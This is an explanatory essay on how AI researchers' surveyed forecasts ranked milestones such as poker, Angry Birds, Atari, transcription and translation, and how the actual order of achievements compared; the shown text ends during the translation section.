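# The order in which experts expected AI milestones to fall, compared with the actual order

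## The surveys and the order the researchers predicted

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do particular tasks. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times with academic partners, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the first round, the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could fold laundry as fast as a clothing-shop employee within 5.6 years, and a 50% chance that they could routinely prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 43.4 years.

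Each such task is a milestone, and its median year is the year by which the combined forecast gives it a 50% chance of being achieved. Sorting the milestones by median year gives the order the researchers predicted. A decade after the first round, AI systems have done enough of the tasks for a comparison between that order and the real one. The comparison needs some care because the predicted order is derived from many separate guesses about dates, and the organisers never asked anyone for an order. How they gathered and combined those guesses determines how reliable a gap between two milestones is.

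### Who answered

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. About one in five (352) responded, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the next two rounds. In 2022 the team contacted a random half of the authors at the same two conferences and received 738 responses. In October 2023 it expanded the survey to six venues, offered each participant $50, and received 2,778 responses. The fourth round, which again surveyed people who had published at top AI venues, had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

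The respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and few had thought much about the subject. In 2023 only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would outdo people at everything. The response rate that year was only 15%, but this is less worrying for a study of order than for a study of dates. If enthusiasts were more likely to reply, they would shift most of the predicted dates earlier together and leave the order roughly unchanged. The 2023 survey also added four venues, which seems to have done little harm to comparisons between rounds, since Grace and colleagues found that authors from those venues held much the same opinions as the rest.

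### The questions

The 2016 questionnaire had 32 milestones, which the team developed through interviews with machine-learning researchers. The list reflects its time, since eight of the milestones concern games and several descriptions cite papers from 2015 and 2016 as the state of the art to beat. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen milestones, so each milestone received between 24 and 52 answers. (In 2023, with far more respondents, each received about 250.) With this design, hardly anyone compared any two given tasks. Only about four people in the whole 2016 sample would, by chance, have seen both the laundry question and the theorem question.

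Respondents had to say when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. They were instructed to ignore whether any lab would choose to. A task can therefore count as feasible even if nobody has built a machine to do it because nobody wants one.

The question came in two wordings, each given to half the respondents. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows the fixed-probabilities wording as respondents saw it. They wrote down the number of years after which they would give the task a 10% chance of being feasible, then did the same for 50% and 90%. The other half saw the fixed-years wording and gave the task's chance of being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

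In every round, respondents gave later dates when asked for the probability by a fixed year than when asked to name a year, although a perfectly consistent forecaster would give equivalent answers to both. The clearest example is high-level machine intelligence, the surveys' term for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the results page for the first round, the median respondent who had to name a year put the even chance 40 years away, while the median respondent who had to name a probability gave only 30% within 40 years. By 2023 the gap had grown, with the even chance 17 years away under the first wording and 34 under the second. No one has established which wording produces better forecasts, so the organisers average the two. Both wordings were used for every milestone, so the effect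 should change the dates much more than the order, although its size may differ between near and distant tasks.

### From three answers to a median year

Whichever wording a respondent got, their answers gave three pairs of a year and a probability. An imaginary respondent might give a task a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. These were the median answers that researchers gave in 2016 about automating the job of truck driver. The analysts fit a smooth curve to the three points to get a probability for every year. They use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, which starts at zero and has two adjustable numbers, shape and scale. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually cannot pass through all three points exactly, so the analysts choose the one with the smallest total squared error. For example, a gamma curve with shape 4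 and a scale of 2.75 years gives 11%, 49% and 93% at 5, 10 and 20 years, which is close to the imaginary respondent's answers.

The analysts then average the curves of everyone who answered on that milestone by taking the mean probability for each year. The median year is when this average curve crosses 50%.

That differs from the middle answer, and the difference can affect the order. Suppose a quarter of respondents think a task is impossible. The average curve can then never rise above 75%, and it reaches 50% only when the remaining respondents are, on average, two-thirds sure that the task is feasible. Two milestones with the same middle answer can therefore get different dates because one has more sceptics. Some respondents did write "never" or "infinity", and in 2023 the team entered such answers as 100 million years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of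 AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. A different method would yield somewhat different medians and could change the order of milestones whose medians are close together.

### The order predicted in 2016

The table sorts 31 of the 32 milestones by the combined medians that Grace and colleagues published for the 2016 survey. Its last column shows each milestone's rank among the same 31 in the 2023 survey, counted from the chart of 2023 forecasts in the 2025 paper.

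| Place in 2016 | Milestone | Median, years from 2016 | Answers in 2016 | Place in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 3 | 39 | 3 |
| 2 | Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 37 | 5 |
| 3 | Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.6 | 30 | 21 |
| 4 | Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 6 | 24 | 12 |
| 5 | Learn to sort lists much longer than those in training | 6.2 | 44 | 20 |
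| 6 | Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 6.6 | 33 | 15 |
| 7 | Answer factoid questions using the web | 7.2 | 46 | 4 |
| 8 | Transcribe accented speech in noise | 7.8 | 33 | 7 |
| 9 | Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 8 | 42 | 9 |
| 10= | Handle telephone banking | 8.2 | 31 | 13 |
| 10= | Write Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 | 36 | 1 |
| 12 | Assemble any Lego set from its instructions | 8.4 | 35 | 26 |
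| 13 | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 | 38 | 19 |
| 14 | Read text aloud like a voice actor | 9 | 43 | 6 |
| 15 | Recognise an object after seeing it once | 9.4 | 32 | 18 |
| 16 | Write a high-grade school history essay | 9.6 | 42 | 2 |
| 17 | Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 9.8 | 38 | 8 |
| 18= | Translate speech in a new language, learning from subtitled films | 10 | 38 | 14 |
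| 18= | Answer questions that have no settled answer | 10 | 47 | 11 |
| 20 | Explain its own moves in games to a layman | 10.2 | 38 | 25 |
| 21 | Produce a song that passes for a given artist's | 10.8 | 41 | 10 |
| 22 | Compose a US top-40 song | 11.4 | 38 | 17 |
| 23 | Create video of a scene from a new angle | 11.6 | 42 | 16 |
| 24 | Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 11.8 | 28 | 28 |
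| 25 | Play a random computer game like a novice within 10 minutes | 12.4 | 44 | 22 |
| 26 | Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 14.8 | 52 | 30 |
| 27 | Translate an unknown language from one parallel text | 16.6 | 35 | 24 |
| 28 | Beat the best Go players after a human amount of practice | 17.6 | 42 | 29 |
| 29 | Write a New York Times bestseller | 33 | 27 | 23 |
| 30 | Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | 45 | 27 |
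| 31 | Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 | 31 | 31 |

The thirty-second milestone is grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes. It belongs somewhere in the upper part of the list, because respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years and the table includes only 19 of them.

The predicted order of related tasks is mostly sensible. Answering factoid questions comes before answering open-ended ones, beating novices at half of the Atari games comes before beating professionals at all of them, and solving Putnam problems, which have known solutions, comes before proving original theorems. Different people answered about each task, so this is some evidence that the averages reflect real opinion and not just noise.

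The predicted milestones are very unevenly spaced. Eighteen of the 31 sit between 7.2 and 11.8 years, often a few months apart, and each of those medians comes from a few dozen people who disagreed widely, so it means little that Lego comes just ahead of the Atari games. No milestone falls between Go, at 17.6 years, and writing a bestselling book, at 33. The bestseller is one of the last three milestones, along with a contest for the best young mathematicians and publishable mathematical research. Respondents expected a machine to fold laundry well before any of these. If the actual order contradicts the predicted one across gaps of that size, neither small samples nor the choice of curve plausibly explains the difference.

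The questionnaire also covered four occupations, in a slightly different format. The predicted order in 2016 was truck driver (by 2027), retail salesperson (by 2031), surgeon (by 2053) and, well after the others, AI researcher.

### How the order changed in 2022 and 2023

The organisers kept all the old questions in later rounds, whether or not they thought machines had already done the task. This helps comparison between rounds but makes the later orders harder to interpret, because a respondent in 2023 who believed a task was already feasible was still asked for a number of years into the future.

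The 2016 and 2023 orders agree on 339 (73%) of the 463 pairs of milestones that did not tie in 2016. Two unrelated lists would agree on about half. Angry Birds and poker stayed in the first five places, and theorems stayed last. The main changes were that text and sound tasks moved earlier in the order and physical tasks moved later. Simple Python code went from joint tenth place to first, the school essay from sixteenth to second, and the song in a given artist's style from twenty-first to tenth. Laundry fell from third to twenty-first and Lego from twelfth to twenty-sixth. In 2016 the researchers expected Lego 25 years before the Putnam contest. By 2023 the two were next to each other in the list, and the 5 km robot race had fallen behind the Putnam.

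A smaller reversal concerns sorting. In 2016, respondents expected a system that learns to sort long lists to arrive before one that writes the code for sorting them. In 2023, respondents expected the code-writing system first of all 31 milestones and the learned sorting twentieth. Perhaps this was because language models were visibly writing code by then, and the learned-sorting question described a research problem from 2015 that was no longer popular.

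The evidence suggests that ChatGPT does not explain the whole reshuffle, although it was released a few months after the 2022 survey and about a year before the 2023 one. Grace and colleagues found that 21 of the 32 milestones moved earlier between those two rounds and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. The bestseller moved forward most. Among respondents with the fixed-probabilities wording, its date came about six years closer and the date for questions without settled answers came five years closer, so both stood further back in the 2022 order than in the 2023 one. StarCraft, Lego and the full set of Atari games moved slightly later. Only 7 of the 32 shifts in the fixed-probabilities answers, including the bestseller's, were statistically significant at the 5% level. Laundry's shift was not significant, and its date hardly changed between the two rounds, so much of its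 long fall down the list had probably happened by 2022. By then the 5.6 years that the first respondents gave it had already run out. The later surveys also gave later years for 15 of the 18 tasks that the team compared with 2016.

Among the occupations, retail salesperson overtook truck driver and became the first of the four.

The team also added seven milestones in 2023, each of which the machine must complete without further human input. Five concern programming and AI research. In the predicted order of that year's 39 milestones, building a website that takes payments came 14th, and fine-tuning an existing language model (training it a little further to raise its score on some benchmark) came 18th. Finding and patching a security flaw in an open-source project with over 100,000 users came 33rd. Replicating a published machine-learning study came 35th, and carrying out a new study and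 writing it up to the standard of a leading conference came 37th. The other two additions were wiring a new house, which came 36th, and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, which came last.

The combined forecast put only six of the 39 milestones more than ten years away. Four of these were new to the survey, namely replicating a machine learning paper, wiring a house, writing a conference paper and solving an open problem in mathematics. The other two were working out the physical laws of a virtual world and proving publishable theorems. Respondents now expected AI to write a bestselling novel some 20 years before it proved publishable theorems, about twice the gap in 2016. So although the researchers had considerably revised their forecasts for books, songs and essays, their belief that research mathematics would come last had, if anything,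 grown stronger.

The title of AI Impacts' 2024 survey sums up respondents' views of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Expected dates could generally move earlier whether or not the order of milestones changed.

### Dating an achievement

We can get the predicted order just by sorting the forecasts. The actual order requires a date for each achievement, and people can disagree about that date even when they agree on every fact.

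Much of the difficulty in dating the milestones comes from their wording. The StarCraft milestone requires the machine to play from video of the screen, so a program that reads unit positions directly from the game's software does not qualify. The Go milestone requires the machine to win after no more practice games than a human professional plays. DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten the champion when the survey went out, but according to the milestone's description it had probably played a hundred million games against itself. Someone who remembers only the short labels would date both milestones too early.

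Several descriptions require more than a single success, using words such as "routinely", "any" or "most". An AI that has proved one publishable theorem does not yet prove theorems routinely, and a robot that builds one Lego set after weeks of preparation for that set has not shown that it can build any set it is given. Demonstrations tend to show the best attempt, and dependable performance can come years after a first success. The descriptions of creative work are looser. A novel has to be "good enough" to reach the bestseller list, and it is not obvious what would settle that other than a novel reaching the list.

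In the surveys, researchers predicted when each task would become feasible, which nobody can observe directly. A public demonstration shows only that the task was feasible by that date. The demonstration probably follows soon after feasibility if rich labs compete over the task, but it may come much later or never if they ignore it. Angry Birds, the goal of an academic competition, is a likely example of a neglected task. Neglected tasks will look harder than they are, which can distort the actual order. Labs may also delay demonstrations by keeping systems secret, but a delay of months will seldom change the order of achievements years apart.

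A milestone's date is the calendar year in which someone first publicly showed a system that meets the whole description, including its qualifiers. A lab's own published result is enough, even if the system never went on sale. If the wording fairly allows two readings with different years, the stricter reading sets the date, and the looser one is worth checking wherever it would change the order. Milestones met in the same year are tied. Those that no one had publicly met by early December 2026 come after all the others, with no order among themselves.

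## Computer games, board games and poker

In 2016 the researchers expected AI to reach the Angry Birds and poker milestones before any others on the list. They placed the other six game milestones at various points in the rest of the order.

| Milestone | Place in 2016 | Median, years from 2016 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds, new levels | 1 | 3 | Not met |
| World Series of Poker | 2 | 3.6 | Met in 2019 |
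| StarCraft 2 from video of the screen | 4 | 6 | Not met |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 6 | 6.6 | Not met |
| All Atari games | 13 | 8.8 | Not met as worded; 2020 if the 57 standard test games count as all |
| Explaining moves to a layman | 20 | 10.2 | Met in 2022, if the layman's impression is the test |
| A random game within 10 minutes | 25 | 12.4 | Not met |
| Go with a human amount of practice | 28 | 17.6 | Not met |

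"Not met" means that no known public result fits the description. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, checked all 32 milestones in February 2023. Of the eight game milestones, he counted only poker and the explanation of moves as met, and he concluded that progress in game playing had been slower than the experts predicted. A few months later, Alexander reached the same verdicts on all eight in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Later results have come closer to some of the unmet milestones, but none clearly meets one.

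### Poker and StarCraft

The poker milestone requires a machine to play "well enough to win the World Series of Poker", a yearly series of tournaments. In July 2019 Noam Brown of Facebook and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University presented Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned by playing against copies of itself, without any human games. After a hand, the program calculated how much better it would have done with a different bet, call or fold. In later hands it more often chose the actions that would have gained the most. To keep the calculation manageable, it treated similar hands as identical and considered only a few sizes of bet.

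Pluribus developed a rough strategy for the whole game by playing against itself for eight days on one 64-core server. During a match, it improved on that strategy by searching a few moves ahead, allowing for opponents who might fold, call or raise more than usual.

In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each against five professionals. It won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), with a standard error of 2.5. Professionals would consider that a very good rate. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. One of them was a former winner of the World Series of Poker main event. Pluribus again won overall.

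Brown and Sandholm gave every player a fresh stack of chips for each hand, whereas a tournament player has to manage one stack while the forced bets rise. But the milestone concerns skill, and weaker players than the professionals Pluribus beat have won the main event. All three judges Alexander cites accepted Pluribus as meeting the milestone. Counting it puts the date about half a year before the experts' median, which makes poker one of their most accurate forecasts. The 2022 respondents, who answered the same question three years after Pluribus, gave 2027. Many had presumably not heard of it, or doubted that the organisers would ask about something already done.

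StarCraft 2 is a strategy game in which two players build armies in real time and see only part of the map. The full wording of the milestone, in the later survey paper by Grace and colleagues, requires a machine to beat the best human players "at least 50% of the time, given a video of the screen". DeepMind's AlphaStar came close. In January 2019 DeepMind revealed that the program had beaten two professionals 5–0 each. That version could see all the visible parts of the map at once, and a version that had to move a camera lost a live game to one of the same players. By October an improved AlphaStar, with a camera view and a limit on how fast it could act, ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official ladder.

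That still falls short in two ways. AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties from the game's software rather than having to find them in a picture, and although it ranked above 99.8% of players, the very best were still ahead of it. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, wrote that StarCraft looked close but that nobody had quite done it as stated. The video requirement was probably the smaller obstacle, since image-recognition systems of 2019 could have learned to identify a fixed set of units. StarCraft's place in the actual order therefore partly reflects DeepMind's choice of interface, and doesn't show that the game was intractable for machines.

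### Atari and the cost of practice

One of the two Atari milestones is to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games "using no game-specific knowledge". The other is to outperform novices on half of the games after 20 minutes of training play. The researchers expected the novice milestone to come about two years earlier, presumably because the opponents are weaker and the machine needs to win at only half of the games.

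In March 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual test set. Grace examined whether this met the milestone. For at least 49 of the games, the baseline came from a professional tester with about two hours' practice on each, and Grace easily found higher human scores online for a few games. The set also includes only 57 of the hundreds of Atari games. But earlier researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a list of suitable titles, so success on them suggests success on most others. Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible. Levermore still marked it unmet three years later. The word "all" supports Levermore's verdict, though many respondents probably had the standard test set in mind. On that reading, the experts' forecast was about five years too late.

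Agent57 used nearly 80 billion frames of play per game, which is about 40 years at normal speed, or roughly 180,000 times the tester's two hours. Its sample efficiency, meaning how much practice a system needs to reach a given level, was very poor. In 2022 DeepMind published a successor that passed the same baseline on all 57 games with 200 times less play, but it still needed about 75 days of play per game.

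A learning program of this kind starts with almost no information about what the screen shows. It tries actions, mostly bad ones, and changes its behaviour slightly whenever the score changes. If a game gives no points until the player has fetched a key and opened a door, the program may play for days before it scores by accident. A person who sees a key and a locked door immediately plans to use the key to open the door. If the program can practise without limit, it needs only more computing time to overcome this handicap, but under a strict limit on practice the handicap is decisive.

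The 20-minute milestone has such a limit. Grace and colleagues told respondents that the best-known Atari program of the time had already outperformed professional testers on 47% of games, but only after hundreds of hours of play. Respondents were in effect predicting how fast the playing time needed would fall. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero, from a group at Tsinghua University, matched or beat the human tester on about half of 26 games after two hours of play on each. The milestone allows a sixth of that time but has weaker opponents, and nobody seems to have measured whether the two differences cancel out. A lab that spent a year on the milestone might well have met it by now.

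Even so, the researchers seem to have predicted the two tasks in the wrong order. On the looser reading, machines have already beaten professionals at all of the games, but there is still no public demonstration of the supposedly easier task.

For Go, the researchers gave much more weight to the limit on practice. The limit was the number of games a top player has played, which the survey estimated at 50,000 for Lee Sedol, the champion who had just lost to AlphaGo. AlphaGo used about a hundred million games, roughly 2,000 times the limit. In 2017 its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play, needed 4.9 million games to surpass the version that had beaten Lee, still about a hundred times the limit.

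Game researchers have had little reason to close the rest of the gap, because self-play games cost almost nothing. A decade after AlphaGo, self-play is still a normal way to build a champion program. A program called Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, by 15 games to one with four draws. It had first played 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

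The amount of practice allowed separates the game milestones that machines have met from those they haven't fairly well. Poker has no limit, and neither does the full set of Atari games, where machines have arguably succeeded. The three milestones with an explicit limit remain unmet. The researchers placed two of them, Go and the unfamiliar game, in the last quarter of their order, so they did not overlook the difficulty of learning from limited practice. But they clearly misjudged the third, the 20-minute Atari task, which they put sixth.

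### Unfamiliar games

The milestone for new games sets the hardest limit. The machine must reach a beginner's level at a randomly chosen computer game, possibly a difficult one, after less than ten minutes of play, though it may train on other games beforehand. In 2016 this seemed to require a new kind of learning program. General-purpose language models now offer another route, since they start an unfamiliar game with a vast amount of knowledge, much as a person does.

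*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on physical puzzles and games without training them on any, with mixed results. In one type of puzzle, the model places a ball so that collisions bring two objects together. It gets up to ten attempts and can look back at its failures. Even the leading models generally solved fewer than 4% of these puzzles on the first attempt, and the best had solved only 23% after ten, so they learned little from their mistakes. In another type, which requires removing blocks in the right order at the right moments, OpenAI's o3 solved 82% within ten attempts. In the phone game Cut the Rope, the best model cleared 26% of levels and the human player cleared 41%.

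Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones are much stronger. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top* (2026) describes a test in which models such as Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs to play 12 competitive games. The researchers then placed these programs on fixed ladders of human entrants. At least one program took first place in six of the 12 games, and results were generally worse where the rules were more complicated. In a version of Pac-Man with simple rules, programs from four of the seven models took first place, while the weakest model's program came tenth.

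First place on such a ladder is far beyond the level of a novice, but the models had time to write, test and revise a program, whereas the milestone is about picking up a game by playing it for a few minutes. Success at a famous game is not conclusive either. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* reports that a bot built on OpenAI's model repeatedly beat the hardest difficulty of Balatro, a popular card game, but the web is full of advice on how to play it. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games, found that people still learn unfamiliar games far faster than any model, according to NYU's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games*.

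A 2026 model could quite possibly match a novice at most games chosen at random. But the milestone also includes the difficult games, and no public test covers those.

### Explaining moves

One game milestone requires a system to explain a machine's moves, in any computer game the machine plays well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman". The system need not be able to play the game itself. The researchers put this milestone 20th in 2016, and by 2023 they had moved it back to 25th. Yet Levermore and Alexander both counted it as already met, and Alexander dates it to 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Experts surveyed a few months before that release had expected it in 2031.

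This verdict depends on the word "feels". ChatGPT could produce a fluent reason for almost any chess move that a user described to it, but that reason could be unrelated to how the chess program chose the move. The milestone is much harder if the explanation has to be true, because a strong game program may choose a move by comparing thousands of positions, with no reason that can be stated in two sentences. The wording makes the layman's impression the test, so 2022 is a defensible date, but it is the least secure of the dates here because neither review rested on an experiment with laymen.

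The researchers probably thought of explanation as a feature to add to each game program, and so as a separate research problem. Instead, it came as a by-product of general skill with language, while the Angry Birds milestone, which they had expected first, was still unmet.

### Angry Birds

The researchers expected AI to "play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" before it reached any other milestone. In the game, the player uses a slingshot to fire birds at structures of wood, ice and stone to destroy the pigs they protect. Most levels take only a few shots. Their median forecast was three years, and those who named years gave it a 90% chance within six. Respondents in 2022 again expected this milestone first, by 2024.

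Angry Birds was on the list because it had its own contest, AIBirds. The contest began in Sydney in 2012, where 16 contestants had five weeks to write a program and human players beat the programs, according to The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds, man triumphs over machine*. The organisers ran it yearly alongside large AI conferences and included a match between humans and machines. The rules are demanding because programs see only screenshots and have no access to the game's physics, as *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* explains.

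A program playing Angry Birds has to locate the slingshot to within a few pixels, or the shot fails. It then has to guess how a pile of blocks will collapse, and a tiny error in the position of one block can change the whole result (Wolter, Haase and Kirsch, 2023, *AI Birds*). Wolter and Haase are at the University of Bamberg, whose program BamBirds has won the Angry Birds contest for AI programs three times. BamBirds mostly follows hand-written rules, such as shooting at whatever holds up a stone above a pig. In the 2016 contest it faced IHSEV, which relied on simulating the physics. IHSEV outscored BamBirds by 470,940 to 280,390 in the quarter-final, where the levels were simple, but lost by 288,720 to 451,250 in the final, where they were complex. When the Bamberg team ran BamBirds on 131 levels from past contests, with five minutes for each, it failed to clear 32.

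People kept expecting programs to beat humans at Angry Birds. In Metaculus' *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* (2016), 70 forecasters gave the programs a 60% chance, but the programs lost. TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* celebrated the university's professor, the best human player that year, for saving the honour of mankind. In 2018 BamBirds came second among the programs, and its team expected the match against humans to be "even tougher" (University of Bamberg, *BamBirds Flying High*). In July 2019, almost exactly at the experts' median date, the organisers Renz, Ge and colleagues (2019) opened their editorial, *AI meets Angry Birds*, by asking whether this could be the year the programs won.

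*Angry AI Birds* (2022) reproduces the competition organisers' later assessment that the best programs played reasonably well but none came close to good human players. No program based on deep learning had even reached the semi-finals. Wolter and colleagues wrote that programs had not come close to average players either. They knew of the survey's forecast but doubted that a program would come near human performance soon.

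Forecasters on Metaculus (2024) later settled on 31 January 2026 as their median date for a program better than the best humans. That date has passed without such a program appearing in public. The closest thing to a recent measurement comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested general models on 34 levels. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cleared 41%, compared with 65% for a human player and 18% for random shots. The models had particular trouble planning how one bird's damage would set up the next shot. Much stronger models have come out since then, so this is weak evidence about what is possible in late 2026. It does suggest that in mid-2025 general ability alone was not enough to beat even a player who was probably far from a champion.

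### Did anyone really try?

The experts' forecast for Angry Birds is defensible because they were predicting only when the task would be feasible, and no leading lab seems to have made a serious attempt at it.

The contest's history supports this defence. Wolter and colleagues report that students did much of the work on BamBirds through projects and theses. In the 2021 final, BamBirds lost to Agent X. According to the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds are vice champions*, Agent X was the work of Daniel Lutalo of the Australian National University, who had found and fixed a weakness in the BamBirds team's published code. That one person could win the world's main contest this way suggests that the field is far from exhausting its options.

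Learning programs had even less of a chance. Contestants had to play through a web browser at normal speed, so they could not collect practice games quickly. The best learning program, DQ-Birds, trained on about 115,000 situations. In the 2017 quarter-final it cleared three of eight levels and scored 185,869 points, against 405,260 for the leader. AlphaGo had roughly a thousand times as many whole games to learn from. A rich lab could have built its own copy of the game, generated millions of levels and let a program practise on thousands of machines. The milestone's wording does not rule this out, since it sets no limit on practice.

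Effort on that scale might still have failed. A program trained in a copy of the game would have had to cope with small differences from the original, which can greatly change how towers collapse. It would also have had to handle levels unlike any in its training, and learning programs of the late 2010s were notoriously bad at that. The organisers had begun to include deceptive levels, designed to defeat programs that take the best immediate shot.

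The defence also does not apply to the Metaculus forecasters in 2016. They were predicting the result of a real contest between specific entrants, and they too thought the machines would probably win. This suggests that people underestimated how hard the game is for machines, perhaps because it is so easy for humans.

The defence is less persuasive for the 20-minute Atari task, because learning from little play has been a popular research problem for years, with a standard test and many competing programs. It is fairly strong for Angry Birds. A determined lab could probably have beaten the best players by the early 2020s, and could almost certainly do so today, given how well coding models now write game-playing programs. However, Angry Birds belongs first in the order only if a lab could have done this before Pluribus won at poker in July 2019, and there is no good evidence that one could.

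## Translation, speech and telephone service

Six of the 2016 milestones concern speech, translation and talking to customers. The researchers put five of them between eighth and eighteenth place, with medians spanning little more than two years. They expected the sixth, translating an unknown language, much later.

| Milestone | Place in 2016 | Median, years from 2016 | Position in December 2026 |
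|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing accented speech in noise | 8 | 7.8 | Met in 2022 |
| Translating as well as an untrained bilingual | 9 | 8 | Met in 2025; 2024 on a looser reading |
| Telephone banking | 10= | 8.2 | Not met as worded |
| Reading aloud like a voice actor | 14 | 9 | Not met as worded; 2022 if single sentences and ordinary listeners are enough |
| Translating speech, learning from subtitled films | 18= | 10 | Not met |
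| Translating an unknown language from one parallel text | 27 | 16.6 | Not met |

When Levermore and Alexander graded the list in 2023, both counted transcription as met and the other five as unmet. The evidence has since changed most for translation.

### Transcription in noise

The transcription milestone requires a machine to transcribe speech in various accents in a noisy place "as well as a typical human can". Researchers usually measure transcription by the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

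In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, which it had trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the web. OpenAI compared it with professional transcribers on 25 recordings. The professionals' error rate was lower by only a fraction of a percentage point, and typical people are worse at transcription than professionals. In a separate test, OpenAI added pub noise to speech. Whisper lost less accuracy than rival programs as the noise grew louder, but OpenAI did not have people transcribe the same clips.

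Patman and Chodroff (2024) made that comparison in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*. They played sentences with different kinds and levels of noise to native speakers of British English and to several programs. The largest version of Whisper beat the human listeners in every condition except pub noise, where they were about equal. That version came out in late 2023, so a very cautious judge might date the milestone to 2023 rather than 2022.

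The case is weaker for accented speech. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) found that five leading commercial systems got 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white speakers. Whisper was trained on far more kinds of speech, but its comparison with professional transcribers did not separate the results by accent.

Either year is slightly earlier than the experts' median forecast of early 2024. The summer 2022 respondents were less accurate, since according to Alexander's table they expected this milestone in 2027, and Whisper came out within weeks of the survey.

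### Translation

To meet the translation milestone, a machine only has to match a person who is fluent in both languages "but unskilled at translation". But it must do so for "most types of text" and "most popular languages", including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic.

In early 2023 Levermore judged that machines had not met the translation milestone, while a commenter who had tried a few passages on ChatGPT thought they had. Both had little evidence. Levermore relied partly on three bilingual friends who believed they could translate web pages better than a machine.

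Much better evidence comes from WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation. Its organisers collect recent texts, which systems are unlikely to have seen in training, and pay professional agencies to translate them. Other professionals then mark the errors in both the human and machine translations and, for most language pairs, score each passage from 0 to 100.

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report results for 11 language pairs. In their result tables, the human translation was in the top group for eight pairs, although they count seven in their summary. It was alone at the top in four pairs, from English into Spanish, Icelandic, Japanese and Russian. The best machine trailed by almost nine points in Icelandic and by less than two in each of the other three.

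The organisers chose harder texts the next year, partly by using a program that predicts how difficult a passage is to translate. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation was in the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or beat the professional translator in ten. The table gives average scores for translation out of English, which are comparable only within a year because the texts and judges changed.

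| From English into | Professional, 2024 | Best machine, 2024 | Professional, 2025 | Best machine, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 89.4 | 89.6 | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech | 92.9 | 91.6 | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Egyptian Arabic | – | – | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Russian | 89.2 | 89.1 | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| Hindi | 88.5 | 91.3 | – | – |
| Spanish | 95.3 | 93.4 | – | – |
| Japanese | 91.8 | 91.1 | 89.2 | 85.8 |
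| Estonian | – | – | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 93.1 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 77.6 |

WMT has no untrained bilinguals for comparison, so its professional translators are a stricter standard than the one in the milestone. A machine that is slightly worse than a professional may still be much better than an amateur. But the quality of agency translations varies. The organisers knew that the 2024 Hindi translation was substandard, and the low Russian score in 2025 suggests another weak translation. Kocmi and colleagues also point out that these translations do not get the editing a published book would.

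Small gaps in the table mean little in practice, because people disagree widely about translation quality. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten annotators who had studied English scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. The standard deviation of their scores for each translation averaged almost 16 points.

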